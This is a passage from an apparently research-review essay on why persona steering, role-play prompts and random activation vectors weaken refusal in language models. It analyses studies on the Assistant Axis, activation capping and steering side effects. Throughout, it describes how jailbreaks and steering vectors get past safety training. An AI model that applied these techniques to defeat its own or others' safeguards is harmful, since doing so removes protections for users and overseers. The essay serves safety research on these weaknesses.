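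These results are suggestive, but in the free-text tests the researchers took the activation from the same layer where they had added or subtracted the vector. The activation they translated therefore still contained the vector, and the model may have been describing the vector itself. This could happen because even the neutral phrase, which contains no request, produced suspicious or friendly continuations. Reading the activation several layers later would have better tested whether the model had combined the user's character with the request. The experiments also don't show that the charitable reading caused the model to comply. The persona vectors may instead have affected refusal directly, since the selfish vector had a cosine of 0.88 with the refusal vector.

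The result may also not carry over to the model's own personas. A user's identity is evidence about the purpose of a request, so a question about opening locks is less worrying from a locksmith than from a burglar. The model's character gives no such evidence, because the user's intentions stay the same when the model plays a careless assistant. The result could still carry over if the vectors represent selfishness in general, whether the user's or the model's. The researchers report checking that their vectors changed how the model perceived the user, but the vectors may also have changed how it represents itself. Most of their results also come from a single model.

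### Harm and justification in reasoning traces

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. If a persona hides the harm in a request, those steps should mention harm less often. *Persona Non Grata* analyses these reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, with personas set by prompt. It uses keyword patterns to count several kinds of sentence, including those that recognise harm and those that justify complying. The table shows the change in matches per trace relative to a neutral persona.

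| Persona | Justification | Harm recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Low conscientiousness | +0.94 | +0.03 |
| Dark Triad (narcissism, manipulation, psychopathy) | +0.80 | −0.12 |
| Anxious and impulsive | +0.79 | −0.05 |
| High neuroticism | +0.15 | −0.31 |
| High conscientiousness and agreeableness | −0.38 | +0.11 |
| High agreeableness | −0.43 | +0.08 |

Low conscientiousness added almost one justification per trace and left harm recognition nearly unchanged. This looks more like justifying a recognized harm than failing to recognize it. The Dark Triad and anxious personas show much the same pattern. High neuroticism best fits the view that personas change how harmful a request looks, because it reduced mentions of harm the most and increased justification only a little.

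The researchers call these keyword counts heuristic and say that humans have not validated the categories. The patterns for harm recognition include words such as "harmful" and "illegal", so a sentence denying that a request is harmful could count as recognising harm. The count could therefore stay the same even if the model's assessment of the request changed.

The justification category in *Persona Non Grata* has a similar problem, because it combines two kinds of reasoning that *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark for labelling harmful reasoning, separates. In some traces the model admits that a request is harmful and overrides the objection, which is evidence against the recognition view. In others the model argues that the request is not harmful, for instance because it is fictional or educational, as the recognition view predicts. Some of the extra 0.94 could therefore support the recognition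 view. Written reasoning may also differ from what the activations represent, so the counts couldn't settle the matter even if the two kinds were separated.

### Role-play prompts and the harm signal

Two recent studies measured the effect of role-play prompts more directly, inside the model. Chua and colleagues tracked Llama-3.1-8B's activations along the harmfulness and refusal directions during three kinds of successful jailbreak. With DAN, a well-known persona jailbreak, the refusal signal fell but the harmfulness signal stayed active in a late layer. With an attack that rewrites the request, the harmfulness signal dropped below zero, so in this comparison the persona, unlike the rewording, left the model's recognition of harm intact.

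Chua and colleagues tested only one persona jailbreak. The rewriting attack is also a reason for caution about their refusal measurements, because the model complied even though the refusal signal was active in that late layer. A high projection there therefore doesn't guarantee a refusal.

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, used more varied prompts and tighter controls. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, and presented both with and without a role-play frame. In each condition they subtracted the mean activation for harmless requests from the mean for harmful ones. Call this difference $r$ without role-play and $\delta$ with it. They then measured how much of the original difference survived:

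$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

A $\rho$ of 1 means that the difference is as strong as before along its original direction, and 0 means that nothing remains along it. In the late layers of three models, on requests where role-play had removed the refusal, $\rho$ was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request itself but only 0.09 to 0.14 just before the answer began. Where the model still refused under role-play, $\rho$ was 0.26 to 0.30 just before the answer. Adding back what role-play had removed at that point restored refusal, in some settings in every case, although the researchers built and tested this repair on the same requests.

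On the simplest interpretation, the model still recognises the harm under role-play, but this information influences the answer less. That would count against the recognition view, but the argument has two gaps. The first is that $\rho$ measures the difference between harmful and harmless requests, not how harmful either looks. If a persona made every request look less harmful by the same amount, the difference would not change and $\rho$ would stay at 1, even though recognition had weakened as the view claims.

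The other gap comes from the order of the text. These models process text from left to right, so instructions placed after a request can't change the activations at the request. Part of each role-play frame comes after the request. If those later instructions led the model to reinterpret the request, the change could appear only at later tokens, which is where the difference shrank.

The persona also contributed fairly little to the effect. Adding it to prompts that already had a scenario and the later instructions raised harmful compliance by an average of 12.4 percentage points, compared with 53.7 for adding the instructions to the scenario. The results therefore concern role-play jailbreaks more than personality.

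### A test of the recognition view

No published study appears to have tracked the harmfulness direction while a trait direction steers the model. The measurement would not be difficult. Researchers would extract the harmfulness direction from the unsteered model at the last token of the instruction, then record the average projection $m$ on it with and without the persona. The useful quantity is where harmful requests fall on the model's normal scale:

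$$H = \frac{m_{\text{harmful, persona}} - m_{\text{harmless, plain}}}{m_{\text{harmful, plain}} - m_{\text{harmless, plain}}}$$

If $H$ is 1, harmful requests look as harmful as they did without the persona, and if $H$ is 0, they look like ordinary harmless ones. Unlike $\rho$, $H$ would fall if the persona made all requests look less harmful.

Adding a trait vector can change the projection $H$ directly, if the vector has a component along the harmfulness direction. The researchers could remove that component before steering and measure $H$ in later layers, where any remaining drop would come from the model's own processing. They would also need to steer with random vectors of the same length, to check that $H$ doesn't fall under any steering of that strength.

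A fall in $H$ would only be correlated with the loss of refusal. To test whether it causes that loss, researchers could restore the harmfulness projection to its normal value while the persona remains active. They should do this only at the instruction tokens, which come before the tokens where Zhao and colleagues found the refusal signal. In the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B, where the harmfulness and refusal directions are closely aligned, they would also have to avoid adding any of the refusal direction. If refusal came back, the persona had weakened it at least partly by changing how harmful the request looked. If $H$ stayed near 1 while the model stopped refusing, the recognition view would be wrong for that persona.

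## The view that personas change the model's self-concept

In some of the role-play experiments, models answered requests that they apparently still represented as harmful. The self-concept view explains this by treating refusal as a habit of the assistant character. Training on ordinary text teaches a language model to continue the words of almost any speaker, and later training makes one character, the assistant, the default. On this view, a model playing a smuggler may represent smuggling as harmful and still explain how to do it, because the character it is playing wouldn't refuse.

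On this view, moving the model back to the assistant character should reduce harmful compliance. To test this without circular reasoning, researchers need a measure of character that doesn't depend on whether the model refuses.

### How Lu and colleagues built the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues looked for such a measure in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They compiled 275 characters, from reviewers and tutors to ghosts and hive minds, with five system prompts for each. Under each prompt, the model answered 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work, for a total of 1,200 answers per character. The researchers kept the answers in which the model played the role and averaged the residual stream over their tokens, mostly at a middle layer. They also averaged it over 1,200 answers that the model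 gave as itself.

They then ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three models, the leading component ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to characters like consultants and reviewers. The default assistant was 3% of the range from the end of this component. On each of the next nine components, it was at least 27% from either end.

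The Assistant Axis itself is a simple difference of means:

$$a = \bar{h}_{\text{assistant}} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bar{h}_k$$

Here $\bar{h}_k$ is the average for the $k$-th of the $K$ characters that the model played fully. At the middle layer of each model, the axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the leading component.

The questions were not requests for harmful help, so the method itself doesn't create a link between the axis and refusal. The axis also seems to partly predate refusal training. When Lu and colleagues steered two base models (models without assistant training) towards the assistant end of the axis, the models more often described their purpose as that of a therapist or consultant.

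However, the axis may capture more than identity. Answers counted as fully in character only if they didn't mention being an AI, while default answers could mention it, so the axis may partly track whether an answer includes an AI disclaimer. In Qwen, the traits at the assistant end include "grounded" and those at the other end include "dramatic", which describe writing style as much as character.

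### Steering towards and away from the assistant

To test whether the axis affects identity, Lu and colleagues gave the models roles such as lawyer or debugger and asked them who they were. Without steering, the models often took the role but still called themselves an AI. Steering away from the assistant end made them more likely to stop identifying as an AI, and Qwen began to invent birthplaces and years of professional experience. This is decent evidence that the axis affects which character the model presents itself as.

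The researchers then tested 1,100 persona jailbreaks covering 44 categories of harm. Each consisted of a persona likely to help with some harm and a question for that persona. The models gave harmful answers in 65.3% to 88.5% of cases, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without the persona. Steering towards the assistant end significantly reduced the share of harmful answers, and steering away raised it slightly.

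Refusals rose only slightly, though, and only in some models. The steered models usually gave a harmless answer to the question instead of refusing. When prompted to play an eco-extremist, for instance, the steered Llama suggested boycotts and reports to regulators.

Many of the questions also lead to harmful answers only when the persona responds. One asks how "you" advise students who are frustrated with a corrupt education system, which an ordinary assistant could answer harmlessly. Much of the rise from below 5% to above 65% may therefore reflect what the character would say rather than a loss of refusal. This fits the idea that behaviour follows character, but it makes the experiment weaker evidence about refusal.

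Another experiment tested whether distance from the assistant predicts harmful answers. The model answered an innocuous question in one of the 275 roles and then received a harmful one. Its position on the axis during the first answer correlated with the rate of harmful second answers at 0.39 to 0.52 in absolute value, which accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. Farther away, the rate depended on the role. The angel and demon roles, for example, are at a similar distance from the assistant, but the demon role led to more harmful answers.

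Leaving the assistant character seems to allow harmful behaviour without being enough to cause it. A single number for how assistant-like the model is can't capture its self-concept, which on this view also depends on which character has replaced the assistant.

The axis and direct overlap also make conflicting predictions about conscientiousness. Lu and colleagues found this trait, among others, near the assistant end of the axis, so steering towards it should help preserve refusal. Direct overlap predicts that steering towards it would weaken refusal, at least in the smaller Llama model, where *Persona Non Grata* found that the trait opposes refusal.

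### Activation capping

Steering adds the same vector whatever the model is doing. Lu and colleagues also tried activation capping, which intervenes only when the model has moved too far from the assistant end. With $a$ scaled to length 1 and a threshold $\tau$, the rule is

$$h' = h - a\,\min(h \cdot a - \tau,\; 0)$$

If the threshold is 5, the rule raises a projection of 3 to 5 by adding 2 units of the axis, and leaves a projection of 6 unchanged. The researchers set the threshold at the 25th percentile of the projections in their collection of role-playing and default answers. They applied the rule at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all in roughly the last 30% of the network.

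Capping reduced harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. A 60% reduction from the starting rates above would leave 26% to 35% of answers harmful, still far more than without the persona. The researchers also chose the threshold and layers using results on these same kinds of test, so the figure may slightly overstate the benefit.

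In one example conversation, Qwen played an information broker who helps with insider trading. Its projection on the axis was low while it answered unethical requests. The user then asked a series of ordinary how-to questions, and the projection rose back into the assistant range. Qwen then refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs. The self-concept view predicts this result, since nobody had intervened on the refusal direction. But the ordinary questions also put more text between the jailbreak and the request, which could have weakened the jailbreak in other ways.

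With capping, Qwen still accepted the broker role but offered ethical alternatives or refused. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the view, because the harmful behaviour stopped while the model stayed in the role. Perhaps capping made the assistant the model's self-concept, and the broker only a part it played. The axis may also track how harmless a character is more than who the character is.

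### A direction that amplifies the active persona

If a persona governs how a model responds to harmful requests, strengthening the active persona should affect an evil character and the assistant differently. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Gemma-3-27B that appears to do this.

They repeatedly gave the model two tasks and recorded which one it chose to complete. From choices among 6,000 tasks, they calculated a utility for each task, a number that is higher the more the model prefers it. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts the utility from the residual stream $x$ at the end of the task prompt:

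$$\hat{\mu} = w^\top x + b$$

The researchers fitted the preference vector $w$ only to choices the model made as the default assistant, but it also carried information about other personas. Under a prompt for an evil character, the model's utilities correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's, but the vector's predictions correlated at +0.24 with the evil character's utilities.

The vector's scores for harmful tasks also changed with the persona. The researchers supplied ready-made answers to harmful requests and to harmless requests on the same topics. Under the assistant, harmful tasks scored 4.5 points lower than harmless ones, but under the evil persona they scored 1.2 points higher. A similar probe on a separate text-embedding model didn't reverse, so the wording of the conversation alone probably can't explain the change. This fits the idea that a persona can change how much the model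 favours a harmful task without hiding the harm. But the reversal occurred only in Gemma, at the end of the supplied answer. At the end of the request, and in Qwen-3.5-122B, the gap only narrowed.

Adding the vector to Gemma's activations under the evil persona raised a judge's average evilness rating from 3.1 to 4.9 on questions asking the model to reflect on itself. Under the assistant persona, the rating stayed at about 1, the bottom of the scale. Harmful compliance rose from 0% to 95% under the evil persona and reached 45% under the assistant persona at the same steering strength. Gilg and colleagues conclude that the change in compliance is "downstream of the persona shift, not a separate effect".

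The design doesn't establish this. Under the assistant persona, the vector produced 45% harmful compliance without making the model any more evil, and stronger steering produced 65%. The vector must therefore be able to weaken refusal without an evil persona.

The extra 50 percentage points under the evil persona could come from the change of character, but there is a simpler possibility. Suppose that the model refuses whenever

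$$R - p - s > \theta$$

where $R$ is the refusal signal that a request produces, $p$ and $s$ are the amounts by which the persona prompt and the steering weaken it, and $\theta$ is the level needed for a refusal. The persona prompt alone might leave every request just above $\theta$, so compliance stays at 0%. Steering alone might take 45% of requests below it, and the two together might take 95%. The results would look the same even if the steering did nothing to the model's character.

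The evilness ratings were meant to rule this out, since questions about the model itself give it nothing harmful to refuse. But the model can also refuse to play the role. In one published example, unsteered Gemma declined to answer as a sadistic character when asked what makes a meaningful life. After steering, it answered in that character's voice. Gilg and colleagues describe the steering in this example as suppressing the refusal and letting the evil voice through, which reverses the order in their conclusion. The average rating of 3.1 before steering could also be a mixture of refusals to play the role and thoroughly evil answers.

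The preference vector does more than suppress refusal. It also controls choices between two harmless tasks, and subtracting it doesn't always produce refusals. Applying it to the text of a harmless task can make the evil persona choose that task, so it doesn't simply increase obedience to the persona prompt. It probably affects both preference and refusal. Removing its refusal component and checking whether the gap between 95% and 45% remains would help separate these effects.

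Removing the vector from Gemma's activations left 98% to 99% of the model's choices unchanged, so the model doesn't need this particular direction to choose. In Qwen-3.5-122B, a preference vector predicted choices very well, but steering with it hardly affected them. The evidence that one direction amplifies the active persona therefore comes from a single model.

### Who the model is and who is asking

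A model represents both its own character and the user's, and either representation could affect refusal. The results of Ghandeharioun and colleagues in the previous section came from user personas, so they would support the self-concept view only if the two representations were closely related.

*The Geometry of Self-Other Distinction in Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares them directly. The researchers extracted a model-persona vector with Chen and colleagues' method. They then presented the same answers to the model as messages from a user, changing only the speaker, and took another difference of means to get a user-persona vector.

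The two vectors were often nearly perpendicular. Both were stable when the researchers recalculated them from different parts of the data, so noise doesn't explain the low cosine. Steering the model towards "I am hostile" should therefore do little, at that layer, to steer it towards "the user is hostile". The low cosine is a good reason not to count evidence about user personas as evidence about self-concept. It is much weaker evidence that the model has an organised representation of self and other, because unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are also nearly perpendicular.

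In the post, the researchers also subtract the user-persona vector from the model-persona vector and steer with the difference. They report that this got past safety training in Qwen and Llama models when neither vector could do so alone. They give only examples as evidence and acknowledge that they have no quantitative measures yet. Zhong and Li, who use the same distinction between model and user personas, found that the model-persona vector for compliance was enough to suppress refusal.

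Steering with the difference also makes the cause harder to identify because it changes both representations. For one trait, the steered model described the user's motives charitably, which fits a changed reading of the request better than a changed self-concept.

The Assistant Axis may combine the two as well. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports a small experiment on one long conversation with Qwen 3 32B. The researchers capped activations along the axis only while the model was writing. Capping barely changed the projections on the user's messages, even though the model was writing as a different character. The researchers suggest that the axis describes the user while the model reads, and the model's own persona only while it writes.

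Lu and colleagues found that the content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next answer fell on the axis. The model's position therefore seems to depend heavily on what the user has just written, which makes it less stable than the word "self-concept" suggests.

This also affects how to interpret capping. Lu and colleagues capped every token, including those in the user's messages, so some of the 60% reduction in harmful answers could come from changing how the model represents the user or the request. Repeating the jailbreak tests with only the model's own tokens capped would show how much of the reduction depends on the character the model plays while writing.

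### Is self-concept more than a label?

The main objection to the self-concept view is that it can redescribe any loss of refusal without explaining it. Whenever a model complies, we can say that it is playing a character who complies. To turn this into an explanation, researchers need to find a direction that represents the model's character and show that removing the persona along that direction restores refusal without any change to the refusal direction.

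Some independent evidence suggests that models represent how far a persona is from the assistant. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), a model acting as the assistant judged whether it had written texts that it had produced under 22 personas. The farther a persona's activations were from the assistant's, the less often the model claimed the text as its own (correlation −0.88), so distance from the assistant predicts self-recognition as well as harmful behaviour. But this distance also rose with how much more surprising the text was to the assistant than to the persona that wrote it, so the model may just be recognising an unfamiliar style.

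The evidence from removing a persona is less favourable. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) extracted the direction that a role-play prompt adds to a harmful request, in a model that doesn't use attention. This persona direction had a cosine of −0.30 with the refusal direction. Suppressing it left harmful compliance at 79.5%, because the model lost the persona but still didn't refuse. Strengthening the refusal direction alone reduced compliance to 38.0%, and doing both reduced it to 17.5%. In this experiment, removing the persona helped only when the researchers also strengthened refusal, as we would expect if the objection is right. The result may not carry over to ordinary chat models, because the persona direction related differently to refusal in the attention-based models that the researchers tested.

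The best reply comes from the capping experiments. Lu and colleagues obtained the axis without using harmful requests, and restoring the model's position on it prevented more than half of the harmful answers without adding the refusal direction. The axis also seems distinct from the refusal direction, since the cosine between them was slightly negative in the two smaller models that Zhong and Li studied. If that also holds in the larger models, capping can't work by pushing directly towards refusal.

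This answers only part of the objection. It links self-concept to a measurable direction that affects harmful compliance, but steering along that direction mostly replaced harmful answers with harmless ones and increased refusals only a little. The strongest evidence that removing a persona direction can restore refusal comes instead from Zhong and Li's compliant direction, which has a small positive cosine with the Assistant Axis. Steering towards compliance therefore moves the model slightly towards the assistant end of the axis, whereas under the self-concept view it should move the model away from that end.

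## The view that any strong intervention weakens refusal

The explanations so far all depend on the direction in which a persona moves the activations. If the cause is instead general disruption from any strong intervention, refusal is fragile and the content of the persona matters little. A drop in refusal after steering with a trait direction may then reflect only the strength of the steering. The best evidence for this view comes from steering with directions that have no meaning.

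### Random directions and harmless features

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) steered Llama, Qwen and Falcon chat models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, using random vectors that were often at least as long as the models' activations. Without steering, the models complied with 0% of harmful requests. An early version of the paper reports that random steering raised average compliance to 17% in Llama 3 8B and 10% in Qwen2.5-7B, across 1,000 vectors and the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. These averages may be too high, because the later conference abstract gives a range of 1% to 13% across models, while the early abstract gave 2% to 27%.

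The researchers also steered Llama 3.1 8B with 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder. The most effective features represented harmless things such as modal verbs and lists of options. Of the 1,000 features, 353 got past refusal on at least five requests. In a separate experiment on the same model, at a different layer and strength, 387 of 1,000 random vectors did the same. When the researchers matched layer and vector length, features raised harmful compliance by 2 to 4 percentage points more than random vectors did, which suggests that whether a direction has a meaning makes only a small difference.

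Direct overlap with the refusal direction doesn't easily explain these results. The 30 most harmful features had an average cosine of 0.027 with that direction, close to what chance would produce. The most harmful of these included both positive and negative cosines.

The effects also depended heavily on the request. No feature worked on more than 35 of the 100 requests, and a vector that worked on one category of harm was often no more likely than usual to work on another. If the vectors weakened refusal in general, they should work on many of the same borderline requests. The pattern looks more like noise that happens to get past refusal on particular requests.

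However, noise of this kind need not weaken refusal on average. Suppose the model refuses when

$$R + e > \theta$$

where $R$ and $\theta$ are the refusal signal and threshold, as before, and $e$ is the shift that a random vector causes. Let $e$ follow a bell curve centred on zero, so it strengthens refusal as often as it weakens it. If every request starts 1.28 standard deviations above $\theta$, harmful compliance rises from 0% to 10%. The vectors that strengthen refusal leave no trace in this figure, because the rate can't fall below 0%.

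If the model answers 0% of the requests without steering, researchers can't tell whether random steering specifically damages refusal or moves it in both directions. They could find out by using requests that the model answers about half the time. Damage to refusal would raise the average answer rate, while shifts centred on zero would leave it at about 50%.

### Steering for compliance and for JSON

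The interventions in those experiments were stronger than a developer would normally want. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) tested two steering vectors with practical uses in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. One was meant to make the models refuse fewer harmless requests, and the other to make them answer in JSON, a structured data format. Both vectors had the intended effect. In Gemma, for example, refusals of harmless requests fell from 18% to 1%, and the share of valid JSON answers rose from 69% to 81%.

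They then tried 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, another public benchmark. The compliance vector raised the rate of harmful compliance in Llama 3 from 2% to 38.5%, and the JSON vector raised it in Llama 2 from 0% to 11.5%. Steering also made an automated jailbreak more effective. In Llama 2, its success rate rose from 77% to 95% with the compliance vector and to about 89% with the JSON vector.

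The compliance result is weak evidence for the fragility view because Xiong and colleagues made the compliance vector by reversing a refusal vector. Although they built it only from harmless instructions, it still pushes against refusal, as the direct-overlap explanation requires. JSON formatting is a better test because it has no obvious connection with refusal. The researchers also didn't choose the strength of the JSON intervention arbitrarily. They set it so that activations reached the average level for prompts that ask for JSON.

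It is less clear how much the JSON vector weakened refusal. The table gives refusal rates on harmful requests from the SorryBench refusal benchmark, according to two automated judges. One is a small classifier trained to recognise refusals, and the other is a language model trained for this benchmark.

| Model | Judge | No steering | Compliance vector | JSON vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Classifier | 85% | 79% | 75% |
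| Llama 2 7B | Language model | 90% | 83% | 86% |
| Llama 3 8B | Classifier | 25% | 11% | 23% |
| Llama 3 8B | Language model | 86% | 30% | 83% |
| Gemma 7B | Classifier | 85% | 53% | 70% |
| Gemma 7B | Language model | 90% | 68% | 85% |

The JSON vector lowered refusal in every row, but by only 3 to 5 points according to the language-model judge. The compliance vector had a much larger effect in Llama 3 and Gemma, so these results don't suggest that all steering is about equally harmful.

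Xiong and colleagues explain the loss of refusal partly by the way an answer begins. Let $x$ be the request and $y$ the answer, and split the answer after its first $k$ tokens:

$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_{\le k} \mid x)\; P(y_{>k} \mid x,\, y_{\le k})$$

The first factor covers the opening, which normally determines whether the model refuses or answers. The second covers the rest, which tends to follow from the opening. Steering makes the model less likely to open with a refusal. To check this, the researchers ran the original and steered models over the same prewritten answers and compared their predictions token by token. The predictions differed most at the first few tokens, especially for harmful requests.

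The JSON vector could weaken refusal by making the model open with a bracket where it would otherwise have apologised. But that effect would be specific to the JSON format, and a vector that doesn't affect the opening might not weaken refusal at all. This explanation is therefore closer to a fourth account of how a vector's content matters than to the view that content is irrelevant.

Xiong and colleagues also argue that steering makes harmful requests look harmless inside the model. If the model detects harm with a score $w \cdot h$, steering changes that score by $\alpha\, w \cdot v$, so the effect again depends on the direction of $v$. They plotted Llama 3's late-layer activations in two dimensions, and 60.8% of the harmful requests crossed to the harmless side with the compliance vector, compared with 58.2% with the JSON vector. Yet refusal in Llama 3, as scored by the language-model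 judge, fell by 56 points with the compliance vector and by 3 with the JSON vector. Crossing to the harmless side of this plot therefore doesn't predict the loss of refusal. The plotting method also distorts distances, and Xiong and colleagues describe the plot as only qualitative.

The later conference abstract of *Steering Externalities* adds truthfulness and reasoning vectors to the list of those that weaken safety. It also softens the February version's general claim that such steering systematically erodes the safety margin, saying only that it can.

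### Random vectors as a control

Researchers can test how much of a trait vector's effect comes from its direction by repeating the experiment with random vectors of the same length, at the same layer and on the same tokens. If the trait vector raises harmful compliance by 30 points and random vectors raise it by 5, the trait vector's direction has to explain about 25 points. Comparing the steered model only with the unsteered model can't separate the effect of the direction from the effect of adding any vector of that length.

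Adding a very long vector to a model's activations can weaken refusal, even if the vector's direction is random. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), vectors in three random directions had no effect when they were shorter than the activations. When they were much longer, one of the three partly broke refusal.

The same result shows why one random vector isn't enough. If a tenth of all random directions break refusal at some length, three random vectors will all leave refusal intact 73% of the time ($0.9^3$), and researchers will wrongly conclude that length has no effect on refusal. A single vector can also make the effect of length look larger than it is. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a study of steering in story writing, found that its one random vector shifted the measured behaviour by 7 to 8 points at the two highest strengths.

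Comparing a trait vector with random vectors of the same length can be too weak a control, even with many random vectors, because vectors of equal length don't necessarily disturb the model equally. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and later layers respond more to some directions. A random vector's length is spread over thousands of directions, many of which the model barely uses. A trait vector comes from real differences between activations, so more of its length probably lies in directions to which later layers are sensitive. It could therefore weaken refusal more than the random vectors do without having any special connection with refusal.

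*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) gives an example of how much direction can matter at a fixed steering coefficient. In Qwen2.5-7B, one vector raised full compliance with harmful requests from 2% to 56%. Another, confined to high-curvature directions, left full compliance at 2% but made 40% of the answers partial and incoherent. In Llama-3.1-8B, the second kind of vector raised refusal from 92% to 100%. The vectors may also have differed in length, in which case the same coefficient would have produced pushes of different sizes.

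Controls built from real activations would be fairer than random vectors. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* includes one, a direction computed after shuffling the texts' labels. Researchers could also use vectors for unrelated traits, or adjust each random vector's length until it changes the model's answers to harmless requests as much as the trait vector does. The harmless features in Korznikov and colleagues' study partly serve as such a control, and they were slightly more damaging than random vectors of equal length.

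None of these controls can show whether a trait vector weakens refusal by overlapping with the refusal direction, by changing how the model judges harm, or by changing the model's self-concept. Random vectors are unlikely to align with the refusal direction, the harmfulness direction or the Assistant Axis, so a trait vector that weakens refusal more than they do could be acting in any of these three ways.

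### Incoherent answers and the harmful-compliance rate

Researchers who count only refusals may mistake a model that produces meaningless text for a compliant one. This error would favour the fragility view, because large random pushes are especially likely to make a model produce such text.

The risk is greatest when researchers detect refusals by searching for typical phrases. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses a safety classifier for harmful requests because a steered answer may contain none of these phrases and still be safe. But classifiers also make mistakes. In Xiong and colleagues' results, unsteered Llama 3 refused 25% of the SorryBench requests according to one judge and 86% according to the other. Such a large disagreement makes a change of a few percentage points hard to interpret.

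*Genesis Steering* (2026) keeps incoherent text out of its harmful compliance rate by using a judge to sort answers into refusals, compliance, off-topic answers and gibberish, and counting only compliance. On 45,200 answers to harmful requests, the rate was 10.0%, compared with 11.5% from the HarmBench classifier that Xiong and colleagues also used. The judge and the classifier agreed on 94.9% of answers, so incoherent text probably adds little to the study's overall rate, though it could matter much more at the highest steering strengths. The Qwen result in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* would rise from 2% to 42% if the judge counted partial answers as compliance.

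Korznikov and colleagues avoided this error by telling their judge to treat incoherent answers as safe. People also checked 100 answers that the judge had labeled harmful and agreed with the label on 94. Their results are therefore good evidence that random steering can produce coherent, harmful answers.

Counting incoherent text as safe can hide damage, though. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, harmful compliance rose with steering strength, then fell once the text began to break down. The fall doesn't mean that refusal recovered. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), a random vector gave a harmful-compliance rate of zero because it pushed the model so hard that it produced only a blank line. That zero would make any trait vector look special by comparison. Researchers therefore need to report the share of incoherent answers for both random and trait vectors.

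### Why fragility can't be the whole explanation

General damage should raise harmful compliance whether researchers add a trait vector or subtract it, and we can separate this shared effect from the part that depends on direction. With $C(\alpha)$ as the harmful-compliance rate at steering strength $\alpha$:

$$E = \frac{C(\alpha) + C(-\alpha)}{2} - C(0), \qquad O = \frac{C(\alpha) - C(-\alpha)}{2}$$

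General damage appears in $E$, and any effect that reverses with the direction appears in $O$. If the rate is 30% without steering, 60% when we add the vector and 10% when we subtract it, then $E$ is 5 points and $O$ is 25. This works only if the baseline is well above zero, because a rate that can't fall makes $E$ positive even when the underlying effect is purely directional.

Li and colleagues met this condition in some of their tests with jailbreak templates. Subtracting their vectors nearly reversed the effect of adding them, which suggests a large $O$ and a small $E$. Fragility also can't explain why some vectors reduced harmful compliance.

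This view also doesn't explain why traits differ so much. Steering Qwen 14B towards self-awareness raised harmful compliance from 4% to 42% without any jailbreak, while steering towards some other traits generally made models refuse more. Differences in vector length could explain some of the variation in the size of the effect, but not why some traits reduce refusal and others increase it.

*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* provides further evidence against this view. It reports that the damage to safety came from a component of the steering vector that contributed little to the intended behaviour, and that removing this component preserved most of the steering effect. If the damage depended only on the vector's strength, removing that component should help only to the extent that it shortened the vector.

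Fragility may still account for part of the effect in some models. In Li and Kasneci's tests on Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest steering in either direction usually raised harmful compliance, which corresponds to a positive $E$. The view is much less plausible for personas set by a prompt, because a prompt adds no outside vector and the activations come from the model's ordinary processing of text. Persona prompts still greatly increased harmful answers in Lu and colleagues' study.

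## How much does cosine similarity explain?

If a trait vector's direction matters as well as its strength, its cosine with the refusal direction may be the property that matters most. Li and colleagues found that this cosine predicted the safety effects of their nine vectors well, but their measure left out any damage common to adding and subtracting a vector. *Persona Non Grata* allows a fuller test because it reports harmful compliance separately for the high and low ends of each Big Five trait. Its trait directions also all have length 1, so no trait gets a longer push than another.

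### Ten single-trait personas in Llama-3.1-8B

The researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B towards 24 personas. Ten change one trait, such as high openness or low openness, and the other fourteen combine several traits by adding their directions. The researchers added the vectors at every token and at eight neighbouring layers, between about a quarter and halfway through the network. The steered model answered about 380 harmful requests in eight areas, including fraud, privacy and medical advice, and Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, labelled each answer safe or unsafe. Without a trait vector, 3.8% of answers were unsafe.

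The researchers also measured the cosine between each trait direction and the refusal direction at 17 layers. The table gives the average for the high end of each trait. The low end has the same cosine with the opposite sign. The last two columns use the split from the previous section. $E$ is the average rise in harmful compliance over the two ends, and $O$ is half the difference between the high end and the low end. Those two columns and the other calculations below are not in the paper but follow from its published figures.

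| Trait | Mean cosine with refusal | High end | Low end | $E$ (points) | $O$ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.090 | 81.0% | 40.7% | 57 | +20 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.164 | 77.2% | 29.5% | 50 | +24 |
| Extraversion | −0.025 | 48.0% | 62.5% | 51 | −7 |
| Agreeableness | −0.105 | 72.3% | 45.3% | 55 | +14 |
| Neuroticism | +0.079 | 8.7% | 62.5% | 32 | −27 |

The cosines are small, but most are larger than chance would produce. Zhong and Li found no cosine above 0.045 in magnitude for random directions in the same model, and only extraversion's is that small. Conscientiousness has a cosine close to the −0.18 that they measured for their "compliant" direction, although being conscientious doesn't imply giving in to harmful requests.

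### Which traits do most damage

Across the ten personas, harmful compliance has a correlation of −0.82 with the cosine. The fitted line is

$$C \approx 0.53 - 1.72\,\cos(v, \hat{r})$$

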